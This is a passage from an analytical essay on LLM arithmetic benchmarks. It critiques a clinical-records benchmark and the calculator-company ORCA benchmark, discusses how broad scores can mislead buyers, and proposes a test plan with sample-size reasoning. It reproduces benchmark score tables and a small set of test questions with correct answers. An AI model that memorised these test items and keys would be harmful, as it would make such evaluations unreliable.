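- **Aggregation:** counting the records that meet a condition.

Each patient's records come in three forms: structured data, a fixed sentence, and wording from real clinical notes with the patient's own values filled in. Nguyen and colleagues say the benchmark has 1,624 items, but the counts they list for each skill add up to 1,424.

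The table shows accuracy in percent, first for structured data and then for note-style text. The models could write out their steps.

| Model | Retrieval | Arithmetic | Comparison | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100 / 98.8 | 97.3 / 93.5 | 86.7 / 72.2 | 78.6 / 62.2 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100 / 96.3 | 96.7 / 92.5 | 95.3 / 83.0 | 82.6 / 71.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.6 / 96.3 | 96.0 / 92.2 | 93.7 / 79.4 | 73.6 / 61.7 |
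| Qwen3 8B, no reasoning | 99.6 / 90.4 | 94.7 / 82.7 | 71.3 / 59.6 | 76.6 / 60.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100 / 89.6 | 89.2 / 82.3 | 67.4 / 52.7 | 60.2 / 49.3 |
| Meditron3-Qwen2.5 7B | 98.3 / 90.0 | 83.3 / 73.5 | 36.3 / 34.2 | 50.3 / 44.3 |

On structured data, the published arithmetic and comparison scores of all 17 models do correlate, at about 0.75. But the six models at the top of the arithmetic range, which scored between 94.7% and 97.3%, again varied widely on comparison, from 71.3% to 95.3%. GPT-5 did best on arithmetic but was 8.6 points behind the cheaper GPT-4.1-mini on comparison.

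To answer these comparison questions, a model has to check every record and then report a time in a set format, so a model that found the right temperature but reported it instead of the time would score zero. That may partly explain why MedGemma, a small medical model, got 71.3% on arithmetic and 1.6% on comparison. Nguyen and colleagues attribute such scores to a failure to reason across many values. Reading the wrong answers would show how many reflect that failure.

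Meditron3-Qwen2.5 is Qwen2.5 7B with additional medical training. It scored 6 points lower than the original on arithmetic and 31 points lower on comparison. A hospital that chose the medical version because it sounded more suitable would get a model that is worse with patients' numbers, at least on this test.

Note-style text lowered most scores. To find the cause, Nguyen and colleagues changed the fixed sentence a little at a time. Missing units and abbreviations such as "HR" for heart rate caused most of the drop, while different punctuation had almost no effect. Some of the drop may come from the benchmark itself, because 4 of 100 converted texts checked were wrong. If 4% of single notes contain an error, a patient with ten notes has about a one-in-three chance of at least one faulty note. This would affect questions about a whole series far more than questions about one reading, and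 the table shows the same pattern.

### Everyday sums, scored by a calculator company

Herambourg, Siuda and colleagues report much lower scores in *The ORCA Benchmark*. ORCA has 500 questions about topics such as savings, body mass index and lottery odds. It comes from Omni Calculator, a company that runs a website of calculators, and the correct answers are the ones those calculators give. The paper concludes that language models should hand precise calculations to dedicated software, so the company has a commercial interest in the result.

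Five chatbots answered the questions in October 2025. An answer had to match the calculator's to the last displayed digit. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 63.0% right, Grok 4 62.8%, DeepSeek V3.2 52.0%, ChatGPT-5 49.4% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 45.2%. Of the errors, 34.7% were in rounding or precision and 33.4% were in calculation. Counting the rounding and precision errors as correct would raise the average score from about 54% to about 70%.

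Some of the models' answers to the sample questions are clearly wrong. Asked for the odds of matching five of six lottery balls drawn from 76, ChatGPT-5 answered 1 in 401,397 instead of 1 in 520,521, because it miscalculated the number of possible draws. Gemini calculated a body mass index of 31.874 and rounded it to 31.8 instead of 31.9.

Other answers are wrong only if you accept the calculator's assumptions. The calculator predicts a puppy's adult weight by dividing the puppy's current weight by its age in weeks and multiplying by 52. DeepSeek used a different rule of thumb and was marked wrong. In a question about saving $500 a month for retirement, the calculator's figure of $1,009,919.76 implies that each year's deposits earn no interest until the year ends. Grok's answer was $46,292 higher. The paper attributes the difference to an error in one step, but that error accounts for only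 $48.

ORCA is fair evidence that popular chatbots in late 2025 made arithmetic errors that people would notice. Its overall scores also depend on rounding rules and choices of formula, so they are a poor measure of number skills.

### Who is misled?

A reader who uses a broad score to tell a strong model from a weak one will usually be right about number skills too, even if the benchmark doesn't test them. No benchmark has to cover everything. Newer models also do well on many direct tests of number skills. GPT-5 found every value in the structured patient records, and the best models of late 2026 make almost no errors in whole-number arithmetic when they can write out the steps. A reader who assumes that a model with a high general score can add will therefore often be right.

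The risk is greater for people with narrower questions, such as which of two strong models to choose or how good a small model with specialist training is. The evidence gives little reason to trust a broad score for either. Published scores can also come from settings that a customer won't pay for. Gemini 3 scored 85.0% on longer numbers but 63.4% with minimal reasoning, which a company might use to save money.

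Newer benchmark suites don't remove this risk, because they don't isolate number skills either. In the scores that Krakauer collected, the latest models have no results for early language tests such as HellaSwag and WinoGrande. They are scored instead on GPQA, MMLU-Pro and SWE-bench Verified, which test hard science questions, broad knowledge and software repair. Some of these items require calculation, but a wrong answer to a physics question may come from an error in the physics rather than the arithmetic.

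Premise 3 has less evidence than premise 2. None of these studies asked buyers or doctors what they take a score to mean, but there are signs that researchers and companies leave scores open to misreading. Only 53.4% of the benchmark papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed gave evidence that the test measured what it was supposed to, and 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results.

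Desai and colleagues describe a similar problem with social bias scores. In recent launches of commercial models, the only bias score is often accuracy on a benchmark called BBQ, which tracks reasoning scores more closely than it tracks other bias scores. A customer could easily mistake better reasoning for less bias. People could make the same kind of mistake about number skills, but nobody has shown how often they do.

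### A test plan

A reader can directly test how a model handles numbers, starting from one problem. An empty warehouse receives cable on Monday and Tuesday and then sells some. How many metres are left? Whatever the amounts, the solution is to add the two deliveries and subtract the sale. The table breaks the problem into parts and gives the correct answers for three sets of values.

| Question | Skill | Small | Large | Decimal |
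|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Monday; Tuesday; sold) | | 9; 7; 5 | 4,831,790; 4,813,970; 2,756,385 | 9.9; 9.11; 5.4 |
| How much arrived on Tuesday? | Retrieval | 7 | 4,813,970 | 9.11 |
| Which of the two deliveries is larger? (numbers only) | Comparison | 9 | 4,831,790 | 9.9 |
| Which calculation gives the amount left? | Reasoning | 9 + 7 − 5 | 4,831,790 + 4,813,970 − 2,756,385 | 9.9 + 9.11 − 5.4 |
| What is the result of that calculation? | Arithmetic | 11 | 6,889,375 | 13.61 |
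| How much is left? | The whole problem | 11 | 6,889,375 | 13.61 |

Monday's delivery is always larger in this example, but the full test should put the larger number second in half of the cases. It should also vary the wording and include abbreviations and missing units, since these caused trouble in the patient records.

The model answers every question under three conditions:

1. **Direct:** it writes only the answer, with reasoning and tools off.
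2. **Reasoning:** it can write out steps, with a fixed token limit.
3. **Tool:** it can run code, and the tester records whether it did and what it entered.

Results with tools should be reported separately because tools can lower scores. When Ouyang and colleagues gave Qwen2.5 14B a simple calculator module, its word-problem score fell from 91.1 to 82.8, largely because its requests to the tool contained errors. With a module that accepted requests in many formats, the score rose to 95.8.

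The tester should keep every raw answer and count answers the scoring program can't read separately from wrong numbers. The program should accept both "13.61 m" and "13.61". This would help show whether a score like Gemini 3's 26.4% came from the model or from the scoring.

The results then go in a table by skill, number type and condition, with no overall average. Suppose a model gets the decimal problem wrong but writes the correct calculation. If it also gets 9.9 + 9.11 − 5.4 wrong when given that calculation alone, the likely fault is arithmetic. If it gets every part right but still fails the whole problem, it has trouble combining the parts. If it fails only in the direct condition, letting it write out steps may be enough.

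#### How many items?

A perfect score on a short test is weaker evidence than it looks. If a model's true error rate is e, the chance that it gets n independent items all right is (1 − e)ⁿ. The highest error rate still compatible with a perfect score, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − e)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − e) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small e, ln(1 − e) is close to −e, so e ≈ 3/n.

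| Items, all correct | Error rate is below about |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 240 (GPT-5's retrieval from structured records) | 1.25% |
| 1,319 (the size of GSM8K's test set) | 0.23% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

GPT-5's perfect score on 240 retrieval items is compatible with about 12 errors in every 1,000 readings, which could matter a great deal in a hospital. The real rate may be far lower, but the test is too small to show it.

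The 3,000 items also have to be independent, so they need different numbers and varied wording. Repeating one question 3,000 times would test only that question. The result applies only to the kinds of numbers and text in the test.

The plan has five questions, three number types and three conditions, or 45 combinations. Showing an error rate below 0.1% for each would take 3,000 answers per combination, or 135,000 in total. At the 6,247 tokens per request that Ni measured for high reasoning, the 45,000 answers in the reasoning condition alone would use about 280 million tokens. Starting with 100 items per combination would use fewer tokens and still expose large weaknesses. The 3,000-item tests could then be limited to the combinations that the job depends on. The 3/n rule applies only when there are no errors. With one error in 3,000 items, the upper limit on the error rate rises from 0.1%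 to about 0.16%.
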